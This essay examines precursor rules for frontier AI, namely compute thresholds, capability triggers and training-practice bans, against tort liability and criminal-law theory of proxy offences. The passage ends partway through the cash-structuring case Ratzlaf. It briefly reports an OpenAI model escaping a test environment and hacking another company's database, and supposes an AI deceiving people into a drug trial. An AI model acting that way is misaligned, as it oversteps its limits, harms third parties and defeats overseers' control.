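# Regulating precursors instead of harms in frontier AI governance

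## What a precursor rule is and why lawmakers use one

A precursor rule is a law that regulates something that comes before a harm, rather than the harm itself. The harm it is meant to prevent is called its target harm. Under drink-driving law, for example, a driver over the alcohol limit commits an offence even if the journey ends safely. In AI governance, the precursor may be the computing power used to build a system, a dangerous ability that testers find in it, or the method a company uses to build it. The European Union and several American states have enacted such rules for the most capable AI systems, and other legislators have proposed stricter ones.

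### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) gives a very small example, the equation y = 3x + 1, which contains two fixed numbers, 3 and 1. The models behind chatbots can contain hundreds of billions of such numbers, called parameters or weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. The weights start at random values. An algorithm then feeds the model the opening of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this across a large share of the text on the internet.

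This stage, pre-training, produces a model that can only continue a text. Developers then train it further, for instance by giving it mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct ones. Ramakrishnan credits that technique with most of the recent gains in both fields. Performance also rises when the finished model uses more computation on each question. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though statutes define the term differently.

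Computing power, or compute, has a simple unit. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of these steps. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed.) Engineers can estimate the total from the model. Each word or word fragment of training text, known as a token, costs about six operations per parameter, so

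training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

and a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. They can also work from the hardware: 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^25. Either sum is possible before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A handful of companies make the chips and a few large cloud providers rent them out, so a regulator also has somewhere to look.

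### Compute, capability and training practice

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties or prohibitions apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and so places extra duties on its developer.

A capability trigger applies once somebody finds that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. For example, a law might forbid a company from releasing a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's own June 2026 report that one of its models could give novices meaningful help of this kind.

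A training-practice ban forbids building a model in a certain way or for a certain purpose, whatever the model later does. For example, a law might prohibit a company from letting AI systems design and train their successors, even if the successors turned out to be harmless.

Compute is the easiest of these precursors to count and the least informative about danger. A capability is much closer to the harm the rule is meant to prevent, but testers can find it only in a model that already exists, and only if their tests are good enough. An inspector enforcing a ban on a training practice would need to know what goes on inside the company.

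### How well a precursor fits

Every precursor is an imperfect stand-in for the harm it targets, so a rule based on one can catch harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct. A speed limit of 50 km/h, meant to prevent road accidents, is over-inclusive because it catches a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road at dawn. It is also under-inclusive because it misses a tired driver doing 45 in fog outside a school. A compute threshold can have both faults, because a very large model may prove harmless while a smaller one with better training methods may be dangerous. Criminal lawyers have long argued over the same problem in proxy offences, which punish conduct only as a means of reaching other, harmful conduct.

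Legislators could instead write an open standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. A court applying it can take account of fog or a nearby school. But drivers cannot be sure in advance what the standard requires, the parties have to argue each case, and the court decides only after the event. A precise rule is easy to check and gives fair warning, but it fits individual cases less well and encourages people to stop just short of breaking it.

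The most general open standard in the common law is the duty to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, and people enforce it by suing for negligence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty already covers AI developers. So the case for a precursor rule has to begin with what lawsuits brought after harm has occurred would fail to do.

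### Why the harms are hard to punish afterwards

The two target harms that dominate the debate are mass-casualty misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to make a pathogen, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Neither has happened on a catastrophic scale. Ramakrishnan finds no successful act of AI-assisted bioterrorism on the public record. The closest case to loss of control in that article occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Courts therefore cannot learn from past catastrophes which precautions work.

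Harms are also hard to trace to a model's developer. Suppose a criminal uses a model to steal somebody's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. A second company that modified the model, an internet platform and the thief may all stand between the developer and the victim. Under negligence law, a plaintiff who proves that the developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury.

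Delay makes this problem worse because a model may cause harm long after training, when other firms may have altered it. A tort claim can then take years, occasionally decades, to reach judgment, so several generations of models could appear before a court ruled on the first.

### Liability after harm or regulation before it

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, supplied the usual framework for choosing between liability for harm and safety regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares them on four factors: whether private parties or public authorities know more about the risk, whether the private parties could pay in full for the harm, whether they might never be sued, and what each system costs to administer.

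A frontier developer knows far more about its models than any agency does. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. But Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that tests for a danger creates evidence that future plaintiffs can use to prove causation or to show that the company knew of the risk. Proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Liability thus gives companies a perverse reason not to look for dangers that society depends on them to find. A legal duty to test and report works against that incentive.

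The strongest argument against relying on liability is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. In the basic model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, the company pays h whenever an accident happens, so it minimises the same sum and takes the right amount of care. But if its assets, A, are smaller than h, it can lose no more than A, so it minimises x + p(x)A and takes too little care.

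Ramakrishnan gives figures that show the size of the gap. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three safety regimes. Putting those figures into the two formulas gives the following, in millions of dollars:

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected harm to society |
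|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer does best with the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. Richer companies can cover more harm before becoming insolvent, but a trillion-dollar harm would bankrupt almost any of them. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer that pays for the comprehensive regime may persuade a jury that it took reasonable care and so owe nothing. That incentive depends on juries recognising good precautions, and Ramakrishnan still regards the insolvency problem as severe.

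Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Insurance could help, since an insurer that prices risk correctly turns a remote loss into a yearly premium. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law would have to require companies to buy it, because they have no interest in insuring against liabilities they would never pay. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what any one of them could pay.

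The textbook remedy for the chance of escaping suit is also to raise damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer who causes harm h faces liability with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. A developer that victims can trace one time in ten should therefore pay ten times the harm when it is held liable. This can work for a small harm, but for a large one the damages would exceed the developer's assets. It cannot work for human extinction because, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes, nobody would be left to sue.

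Administrative cost is the least decisive factor here. Liability costs little until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar a victim receives. A regulator would also have few frontier developers to supervise, provided the rule's threshold is high enough to exclude everyone else.

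Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation, while ordinary torts should be handled mainly through liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell modeled regulators who know too little and injurers who sometimes escape paying. Under those conditions each method fails alone, and using both is generally better.

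### The case for law based on harm

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) makes the fullest argument for waiting until harm occurs. Frontier developers create risks that fall on other people, and the direct remedy is to make the developers pay. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for new ways to reduce risk, including ones no regulator has thought of. A jury knows more than an agency writing a rule, because it examines one system after a particular failure, while the agency must guess how dangerous a class of models is before any of them has failed. Liability also spares developers whose models never hurt anyone, whereas a compute threshold may burden them.

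Weil's answer to the insolvency problem is to charge developers for near misses, while they are still solvent and the courts still function. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial is short of volunteers and deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury also finds that deploying a system so willing to deceive carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each plaintiff would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

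The scheme would need a change in the law, because American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike high multiples of the compensation. The multiple here is 200. The scheme also depends on near misses, and Weil accepts that it works badly if they are unlikely. For companies that underestimate their own risks, Weil would add compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. This duty, which Weil calls "a bit of a hybrid", is a capability trigger because it depends on what a developer's model can do and applies before any harm occurs.

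Proving causation may be less of a problem in court than critics of tort law fear. Judges have loosened the rules of proof when strict ones would have shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, most importantly in asbestos cases. Ramakrishnan expects them to give similar leeway to people who can show that an AI developer was careless.

Rules on uses are the other form of law that stays close to the harm. They forbid particular uses of a model without regulating the model itself. The AI Act, for instance, bans social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Such rules suit a general-purpose technology, since the same model may write a school timetable or a computer worm. They do little to stop a terrorist who already intends to break the law, and they do not cover a model that escapes during testing, before it has any users.

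Opinion has shifted on how far lawmakers can rely on tort law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds it reasonably well suited to many harms but weakest at governing frontier development. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued that building on tort law was better than regulating early, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 they were emerging, and Ramakrishnan called regulation before harm "urgently required", with negligence law as the backstop.

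### Bans defined by catastrophe

Some campaigners want an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In September 2025, Katalina Hernandez argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that this definition cannot work as law, because the ban would apply only after extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Hernandez argues that a workable ban has to specify the features that make the outcome possible, as nuclear treaties specify quantities of fissile material. Hernandez's examples, offered only as illustrations, are the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically. Hernandez adds that liability for crossing such a line should be strict, with penalties too heavy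 for a company to treat as a business expense.

The argument is conclusive against a ban that applies only after the outcome. It is weaker against a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction, since a regulator might in principle judge that risk beforehand. But that version is vague, because there is no agreed way to tell which systems it covers. Hernandez's legal parallels also vary in how well they fit. European data protection law allows fines for poor security without any breach. Product liability, another of the examples, requires no proof of fault but still applies only after a defective product has injured someone.

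One reader on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, doubted that anyone was making the kind of proposal it criticized, since most proposed bans already use training compute or limits on chips. Hernandez conceded that the claim was too broad and fitted campaigners' language better than drafted proposals. Another reader pointed out that a slogan need not contain a definition. Campaigners for the American ban on "assault weapons" used that loose phrase, and the statute then listed models, features and magazine sizes. Hernandez replied that campaigners still need an answer when a lawmaker asks exactly what to prohibit.

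A third commenter argued that the same statute's precision did little to reduce gun deaths, because many of the listed features concerned a rifle's military look while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter saw a similar danger in compute limits, which would work if dangerous AI needs ever larger training runs but fail if it comes from better algorithms. According to the commenter, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000 about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model.

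Hernandez argues for precise lines partly by citing tax, where multinationals follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. A commenter working in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. It keeps its lines vague, publishes guidance, and penalises companies that exploit a loophole in bad faith, even if the text of the law allows it. The commenter credited the authority's professionalism with preventing the corruption and instability such discretion might cause. Hernandez doubted that the approach would work in Europe, and worried that companies would move their riskiest projects to more lenient countries.

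Others would start with a deliberately over-inclusive definition and narrow it as knowledge improves. They argue that waiting for an accurate definition leaves less time to act and gives the industry longer to organise against regulation. The commenter who made this argument most fully also admitted that the approach is difficult because legislatures pass narrow rules based on mature knowledge more readily than broad rules based on caution.

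## How criminal law defends and criticises punishing stand-ins

Criminal courts regularly convict people who have not hurt anyone. Some were trying to cause harm when the police stopped them. Others had no harmful aim but broke a rule that exists because people who do cause harm often behave in the same way. The two kinds of offence differ in their mental element, meaning what a person must have intended, known or risked to be guilty. This difference matters for AI because hardly anyone who trains a frontier model is trying to cause a catastrophe, so a law that required proof of that aim would catch almost nobody.

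### Offences that require a harmful aim

An inchoate offence is complete before the harm occurs. The most familiar example is attempt. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to commit the full offence and did more than merely prepare for it. Someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses is guilty of attempted murder only if they intended to kill. Intending to cause serious injury would be enough for murder if the neighbour died, but not for attempted murder. Because there is no injury to point to, the law relies more on what the defendant intended.

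Conspiracy covers even earlier conduct. Two people commit conspiracy when they agree to rob a bank and intend the robbery to take place. The general US federal conspiracy statute also requires one of them to take a step towards the crime, but that step can be as innocent as renting a car.

Preparing alone for a crime is usually lawful, though legislatures have made exceptions for terrorism. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to do anything in preparation for a terrorist act. That can include buying fertiliser, but only if the buyer intends to commit terrorism or help someone else do so.

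Possession offences differ in whether they require intent to use the item in a crime. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2021) compares laws against carrying burglary tools. Virginia's law requires proof that the carrier meant to use the tools in a burglary, which makes the offence inchoate. An English statute of 1851 required little more than knowledge of having them. New York's law covers tools "commonly used" for burglary, which has allowed courts to convict people for carrying a screwdriver.

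Other offences require that a person was aware of a risk, but not that they wanted to cause harm. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, makes it a crime to recklessly put other people in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness here means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

### Offences that do not

A proxy offence does not require the offender to intend the harm it is meant to prevent, and often does not require awareness of that harm. Scholars disagree about which offences count. Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, defined a proxy crime in 2017 as an offence whose purpose is something other than preventing the conduct it names. Michael Moore, who may have been the first to use the term, applies it to offences that punish a morally innocent act as a stand-in for a wrongful act or state of mind. Other writers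 include any offence with a precise but over-inclusive definition, such as speeding.

Bystranowski and Mungan define a proxy crime more narrowly, as conduct that society has no independent reason to deter but punishes to reduce the harm from some other activity. Carrying a crowbar qualifies because it harms nobody until someone commits a burglary. The definition excludes drink-driving, because drunk drivers are dangerous on average even if they do nothing else wrong.

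The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote of "presumed offences", acts that the law punished as signs of some other crime. In eighteenth-century England, it was a felony for the mother of an illegitimate child to conceal its birth, because legislators took concealment as a sign of infanticide. Bentham distinguished these offences from attempts and acts of preparation, which imply an intention to commit the main crime. He also thought that legislators created presumed offences out of distrust, turning a piece of evidence into a crime because they expected juries to be too lenient.

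Bystranowski and Mungan sort proxy crimes by how the conduct relates to the target wrong:

- **It comes before the wrong and makes it easier.** Burglary tools belong here. So does possessing more than 28 grams of cocaine, which Florida treats as a sign of dealing.
- **It comes afterwards and protects the proceeds or hides the crime.** An example is taking more than $10,000 in cash across the American border without declaring it.
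- **It is the wrong itself with an awkward element left out.** Bribery requires proof that an official took money in exchange for a favour. The offence of accepting an illegal gratuity drops the exchange.

The categories differ in how easily an offender can get round the law. An official cannot take a bribe without taking a gift, so the gratuities offence catches every bribe that comes to light. A burglar can get round a ban on possessing crowbars by breaking a window with a brick. The AI precursors are all like the crowbar, because they come before the harm and a determined developer may find a way to cause it without them.

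### Where the AI precursors fall

A compute threshold is the clearest proxy of the three AI precursors. A company breaks such a rule by performing too many arithmetic operations, or by performing them without filing the right documents, whatever its reasons. Whether the rule meets Bystranowski and Mungan's narrow definition depends on the target harm. A large model helps terrorists only when a terrorist misuses it, so for that harm compute is like the crowbar. Loss of control requires no further human wrongdoer, so if very large training runs were dangerous on average, starting one would be more like drink-driving, and the case for prohibiting it would be stronger. Road-safety researchers could work out the danger of alcohol from accident records, but nobody has comparable records for large training runs.

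Compute is also weaker evidence of a person's intentions than burglary tools are. Carrying a crowbar in a coat at midnight is some evidence of a guilty purpose, whereas a large training run mostly shows that the developer has a lot of money. A compute threshold therefore does little to identify wrongdoers, but it is useful because it lets a regulator step in early.

A capability trigger can resemble the offence of reckless endangerment, depending on how legislators draft it. Suppose a company releases a model after its own tests show that the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The company knows about the danger, so a law could punish it for the release without treating it as if it had intended an attack. If the same law also covered a company whose tests had missed this capability, it would impose strict liability on that company.

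A ban on a training practice is a proxy offence, although it can resemble an inchoate offence when its text includes an intention, such as having the model design its successor. A person who prepares a bomb attack, which is an inchoate offence, intends the deaths, but the ban requires only an intention to build a certain kind of system. A developer who hoped the system would cure cancer would be just as guilty as one who did not care what it did. Because the ban requires that intention, nobody could break it by accident.

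### When a stand-in is worth punishing

Economists of crime ask whether a proxy offence prevents more harm than it costs. Bystranowski and Mungan set this out in a model with two groups, potential offenders and law-abiding people. Potential offenders make up a share γ of the population, and the penalty has severity s. The gain from the law is

γ[H(0) − H(s)] + γpH(s)

where H(s) is the average harm that potential offenders would cause under that penalty if nobody stopped them, and p is the extra chance that the law lets the police stop them in time. The first term measures deterrence and the second measures prevention. The loss is

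(1 − γ)B(s) + (k + σs)[γc(s) + (1 − γ)b(s)]

Here B(s) is the value of the harmless activity that law-abiding people give up. Each case has a fixed cost k, which includes searches and legal proceedings, and a further cost σ for every unit of punishment. The last bracket is the number of people punished, where c(s) and b(s) are the proportions of offenders and law-abiding people.

The law is worth having if the gain exceeds the loss at some level of penalty. That is less likely if early enforcement prevents little harm (low p), each case is expensive to bring (high k), few of those who engage in the conduct are offenders (low γ), or punishment itself is costly (high σ). It is also less likely if law-abiding people quickly abandon useful activity as penalties rise, or if offenders hardly respond.

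The definition of the offence affects both how much crime the law prevents and how much it burdens innocent people. A law against carrying any tool that could help a burglar would let the police stop many burglaries, but it would also burden plumbers. Limiting the law to tools that only burglars carry would spare the plumbers but miss more burglars. A requirement to declare cash at the border does better on both counts, because customs officers are already searching luggage and honest travellers only have to fill in a form.

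Deterrence is not always necessary. If the penalty is close to zero, law-abiding people give up almost nothing, and the comparison reduces to

γpH(0) > k[γc(0) + (1 − γ)b(0)]

so a law with trivial penalties can still pay for itself if it allows the authorities to prevent enough harm and costs little to enforce. This is the economic argument for making AI developers report large training runs. It works only if the regulator can do something useful with the reports. A stricter rule also has to overcome the problem of substitution: if developers can reach the same dangerous ability with less compute, H(s) will barely fall however severe the penalty.

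### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that developers train 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and that each dangerous model will cause $1 billion of harm if nobody intervenes. A compute threshold flags 40 models, of which eight are dangerous and 32 are harmless, so it misses two dangerous models.

Legislators are considering two rules for the flagged models. A reporting duty would cost $1 million per model and prevent 30 per cent of the harm from each dangerous one. A ban would prevent all of that harm, but society would lose $500 million in benefits for each harmless model banned.

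| | Reporting duty | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 8 × $1 billion × 30% = $2.4 billion | 8 × $1 billion = $8 billion |
| Cost | 40 × $1 million = $40 million | 32 × $500 million = $16 billion |
| Net result | gain of $2.36 billion | loss of $8 billion |

The duty passes easily, because the reports are so cheap that it would break even if it averted only 0.5 per cent of the harm. The ban fails unless the harm per dangerous model exceeds $2 billion, because only then does the harm from eight dangerous models outweigh the value of 32 harmless ones.

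The ban can pass this test and still be the worse choice. At $2.5 billion of harm per dangerous model, the ban would produce a net gain of $4 billion, but the duty would produce nearly $6 billion. The ban produces the larger gain only when the harm reaches about $2.85 billion. Somebody who expects a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions will therefore favour the ban, while somebody who agrees on every other number but expects ordinary accidents will favour the duty. Neither rule affects the two dangerous models below the threshold.

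### Why the calculation does not settle fairness

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, as consequentialists do when they judge a punishment by its effects. Retributivists believe the state may punish people only for what they have done and only as much as they deserve. The 32 harmless developers have done the same thing whether a dangerous model elsewhere would cause $1 billion of harm or $3 billion, so the higher figure gives the state no better reason to condemn them, even though it makes the ban worthwhile.

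The same problem appears in the rules of proof. *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* (Bystranowski, 2017) argues that a proxy offence in effect lowers the burden of proof. Suppose that a crime has three elements and prosecutors often fail to prove the third. The legislature can create a new offence consisting of the first two. Prosecutors must still prove those two beyond reasonable doubt, but they no longer have to prove the third, which is what made the conduct worth punishing. In the example above, only one flagged model in five is dangerous. No criminal court would convict a developer of building a dangerous model on a one-in-five chance, but a criminal ban would let it convict, without proof of danger, any developer who trained above the threshold.

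Moore objects that a proxy offence is unnecessary if the innocent-looking act proves that the defendant committed the main crime, because prosecutors can then charge the main crime. If the act does not prove this, the proxy evades the standard of proof. Moore also rejects proxy offences that aim only to let the police step in early, arguing that prevention cannot justify punishing somebody who has done nothing wrong.

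The United States Supreme Court took a similar view of punishment in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Customs officers found more than $350,000 in the luggage of a man who had not declared it. He said he was taking it abroad to repay a loan from relatives, and prosecutors did not prove that the money came from crime. The Court held that confiscating all of it was grossly disproportionate to a failure to report. Bystranowski points out that the majority never asked how many people who hide large sums from customs are money launderers. The majority found it sufficient that a person could commit the offence without laundering money.

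Consequentialists defend proxy offences on several grounds. A precise rule gives fair warning, since a drug user can stay below 28 grams more easily than below a "large quantity". Legislatures can also reflect the weaker evidence by punishing proxy offences less severely than the crimes they stand in for, and they usually do punish them less. Bystranowski draws a third argument from the economist Louis Kaplow. A stricter standard of proof makes people less afraid of innocent but suspicious-looking activity, so more of them do it and end up in court. Courts could then convict a smaller proportion of innocent defendants but a larger number of them. This would not persuade most retributivists, who object to convicting a particular person without knowing that the person is guilty, whatever the total number of wrongful convictions. Bystranowski takes neither side, but finds their indifference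 to the total troubling.

These arguments apply differently to the two rules in the example. A harmless developer can avoid any penalty under the reporting duty by spending $1 million on a report, but under the ban it has to abandon a project worth $500 million. The form of the penalty also matters. The retributivist objection is about condemnation, so it is strongest against imprisoning an engineer for training a harmless model and much weaker against a civil fine for a late report.

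### A defence for harmless defendants

Bystranowski and Mungan propose a compromise between keeping proxy offences and abolishing them. The law would keep the offence but allow an affirmative defence, which the accused has to raise and support with evidence. For example, prosecutors would still not have to prove that an official who accepted a gift had made a corrupt bargain, but the official could escape conviction by showing that there was no favour in return.

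Legislators could choose how much the defendant has to prove. The strictest standard would require the official to prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was no corrupt bargain. A lower standard would require the official to show only that innocence was more likely than not. The most lenient would require just enough evidence to raise a reasonable doubt. Even this differs from an ordinary bribery trial, because if neither side produced any evidence about a bargain, the official would be convicted of the proxy offence but acquitted of bribery. The burden falls on the official, who can most easily find out what happened. Bystranowski and Mungan argue that even the strictest version is usually better than no defence, since it helps some innocent people and very few guilty ones.

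American constitutional law limits this technique without ruling it out. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court required a rational connection between what prosecutors prove and what the law presumes from it. A federal appeals court applied that test in 1956 to the case of a man who had a sledgehammer, an axe and a hacksaw in his car. It struck down a law that presumed a criminal purpose from possessing such tools, because they have so many legitimate uses. But in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let the state require murder defendants to prove extreme emotional disturbance, because the statute treated it as a defence rather than as part of the crime. Who has to prove a fact can therefore depend on how the statute is drafted.

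A defence could improve the illustrative ban, but how much would depend on the quality of the evidence before the courts. If 20 of the 32 harmless developers could prove that their models were safe, the loss would fall from $16 billion to $6 billion, below the $8 billion of harm averted, and the ban would pass. But if three dangerous developers also persuaded the court, the harm averted would fall to $5 billion and the ban would fail again.

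That is a serious difficulty for frontier AI. Bystranowski and Mungan exclude from their argument matters on which even innocent defendants are unlikely to have evidence, and the safety of a model may be one of them. An official usually knows why a friend sent a case of wine, but a developer can show only that its tests found no dangerous ability, not that better tests would have found none. A ban on training adds another obstacle, because the developer cannot test a model that the law forbids it to create. A defence fits better in a rule on releasing models, or in a procedure where the developer makes its case to a regulator before risking a penalty.

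### Must punished conduct be wrong?

Some critics would reject proxy offences even if they came with a defence. Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, would replace the usual list of crimes with a single one, based on a person's culpability for the risks they impose on others. The obvious objection is that such a crime would be vague, and people need precise rules to know what they may do. Alexander and Ferzan answer that vagueness has other remedies. Proxy crimes bring their own problems, including punishment that does not match culpability, several punishments for one act, and people who break a rule because they did not know it existed. Alexander and Ferzan also reject the defence that a proxy crime is a mere barrier, like a wall or a speed bump, because a speed bump slows down every driver without accusing any of them of a crime.

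In earlier work, Alexander and Ferzan were more open to precise rules where people are bad at judging risk. A driver who has had four drinks, for example, is a poor judge of whether it is safe to drive. One could say the same of a company that stands to make billions from a new model and fears that a rival will release one first. Husak objects that this argument assumes the legislature judges the risk better than the person it restrains. That is a safe assumption about drunk drivers, but not about frontier developers and their own models.

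In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to prevent harm, but want firm limits on offences that criminalise conduct long before harm occurs. A person who has only begun to prepare a crime may still decide against it, and early punishment denies them that chance. Ashworth and Zedner are also wary of holding one person liable for what another may later choose to do, unless the first encouraged or helped the second or had a duty to prevent the harm. This concern applies to AI misuse, where a stranger must decide to carry out the attack. It has less force against rules on loss of control, where no other person chooses to cause the harm.

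The philosopher Antony Duff argues in *The Realm of Criminal Law* (2018) that the state may criminalise conduct only if it is wrong independently of the criminal law. He allows that a non-criminal regulation can make conduct wrong. Driving on the left, for example, becomes wrong in a country whose traffic rules require everyone to keep right. Running a large computation is not immoral in itself, but legislators could use Duff's reasoning to justify an offence based on a compute threshold. They would first have to show that the regulation setting the threshold serves the common good without imposing unreasonable burdens, and then that breaking it wrongs the public.

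Some people, such as a developer with excellent grounds for thinking its model harmless, will still break a justified regulation without doing anything wrong. Duff would keep the offence but have courts dismiss cases in which the defendant neither caused nor threatened the harm the law was meant to prevent. This gives judges and prosecutors a great deal of discretion. In an AI case, they would have to decide how dangerous the model was, which is the question a numerical threshold lets them avoid.

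*Mala prohibita* are offences that are wrong only because the law forbids them. In *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, Ambrose Lee and Alexander Sarch consider three ways to resolve the dispute: give up the requirement that punished conduct be wrong, give up these offences, or show that committing them really is wrong.

Youngjae Lee, a law professor at Fordham University, takes the last of these routes. Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, divides a defendant's total culpability into two parts:

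total culpability = culpability for disobedience + culpability for the act itself

A driver who knowingly breaks the speed limit on an empty road may deserve almost no blame for the act itself, but has still disobeyed the law. Lee argues that disobedience is wrong when the rule belongs to a reasonably just system that makes ordinary life possible and that everyone has a duty to support. A driver who knowingly speeds past a school also endangers children, and so deserves a heavier penalty. By the same reasoning, a developer that knowingly trained a harmless model above a legal limit would deserve some punishment, but less than one that also knew its model was dangerous.

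People cannot disobey a rule if they do not realise they are breaking it, so Lee concludes that disobedience cannot justify strict liability. The argument from disobedience therefore does not support Hernandez's proposal to punish developers who cross a dangerous line whether or not they are at fault.

Punishing disobedience suits some precursors better than others, as Lee's discussion of drink-driving helps to show. New York forbids driving with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 per cent, but drivers cannot feel their blood-alcohol level. In one study that Lee cites, 37 per cent of people over the legal limit reported feeling only a slight buzz or none at all. It is hard to say what command such a driver has disobeyed, except perhaps a vaguer one against drinking and driving. A company that exceeds a compute threshold, by contrast, will normally know it has. Dangerous capabilities are more like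 blood alcohol, because a model may have one without its developer seeing any sign of it. Punishing disobedience therefore fits compute thresholds better than capability thresholds, even though compute is the poorer indicator of danger.

Lee accepts that the duty to obey a law weakens when the law does not serve the common good, or when most people ignore it. A business that refuses to pay bribes when all its competitors pay them may be doing more than its fair share. Developers could make the same complaint about a national limit on training if foreign rivals faced none. In the bribery case, Lee answers that somebody has to begin, and that a government may use the criminal law to get cooperation started.

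Deference also depends on who knows more. Lee gives the example, based on a real prosecution, of an engineering professor who gave foreign graduate students access to data on military drones without an export licence. The professor may have been right that the students posed no threat, but Lee still thinks the disobedience was probably culpable, because private citizens rarely know better than the government what endangers national security. A frontier developer has a better claim to know more than the government about its own model, but not about what hostile states or terrorists might do with it.

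In a later essay, *Mala Prohibita, the Wrongfulness Constraint, and the Problem of Overcriminalization* (2022), Lee doubts that the dispute about wrongfulness does much to restrain legislatures, because they have so many ways of showing that a breach is wrong that few offences would fail the test. Laws that pass it can still be used to oppress people. For a compute threshold, this shifts attention from whether crossing it is wrong to the powers it gives officials over the people who cross it.

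## Two older precursor laws with measured results: cash structuring and drug ingredients

Rules on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their results, but two American precursor laws have been in force for decades. One makes it a crime to split up cash transactions to keep a bank from reporting them, and the other restricts the ingredients of methamphetamine. Auditors and economists have studied both, so there is evidence on whom each law caught, how people got around it, and what officials did with the powers it gave them.

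### The $10,000 reporting rule

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Several transactions on the same day count together. The reports help investigators find money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes, so a large cash transaction is the precursor and those crimes are the target harms.

A customer with $18,000 can easily avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, which lawyers call structuring. Justice Harry Blackmun recounted the history of the offence in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). At first no statute expressly forbade structuring. Prosecutors relied on a general law against concealing facts from federal agencies, but appeals courts disagreed about whether it applied, because the bank, not the customer, had the duty to report. In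 1986 Congress made it an offence to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report.

Structuring is two steps away from the harm. The bank's report is a proxy for evidence of a crime, and structuring is the offence of trying to avoid that report. Prosecutors must prove intention, as they must for attempt, but only an intention to prevent a report. Someone who splits $2,000 into four deposits of $500 is not guilty, because the bank would not have reported a single deposit of $2,000.

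### What Ratzlaf had to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and they provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Ratzlaf bought several cheques, each from a different bank and for less than $10,000, and a jury convicted him of structuring.

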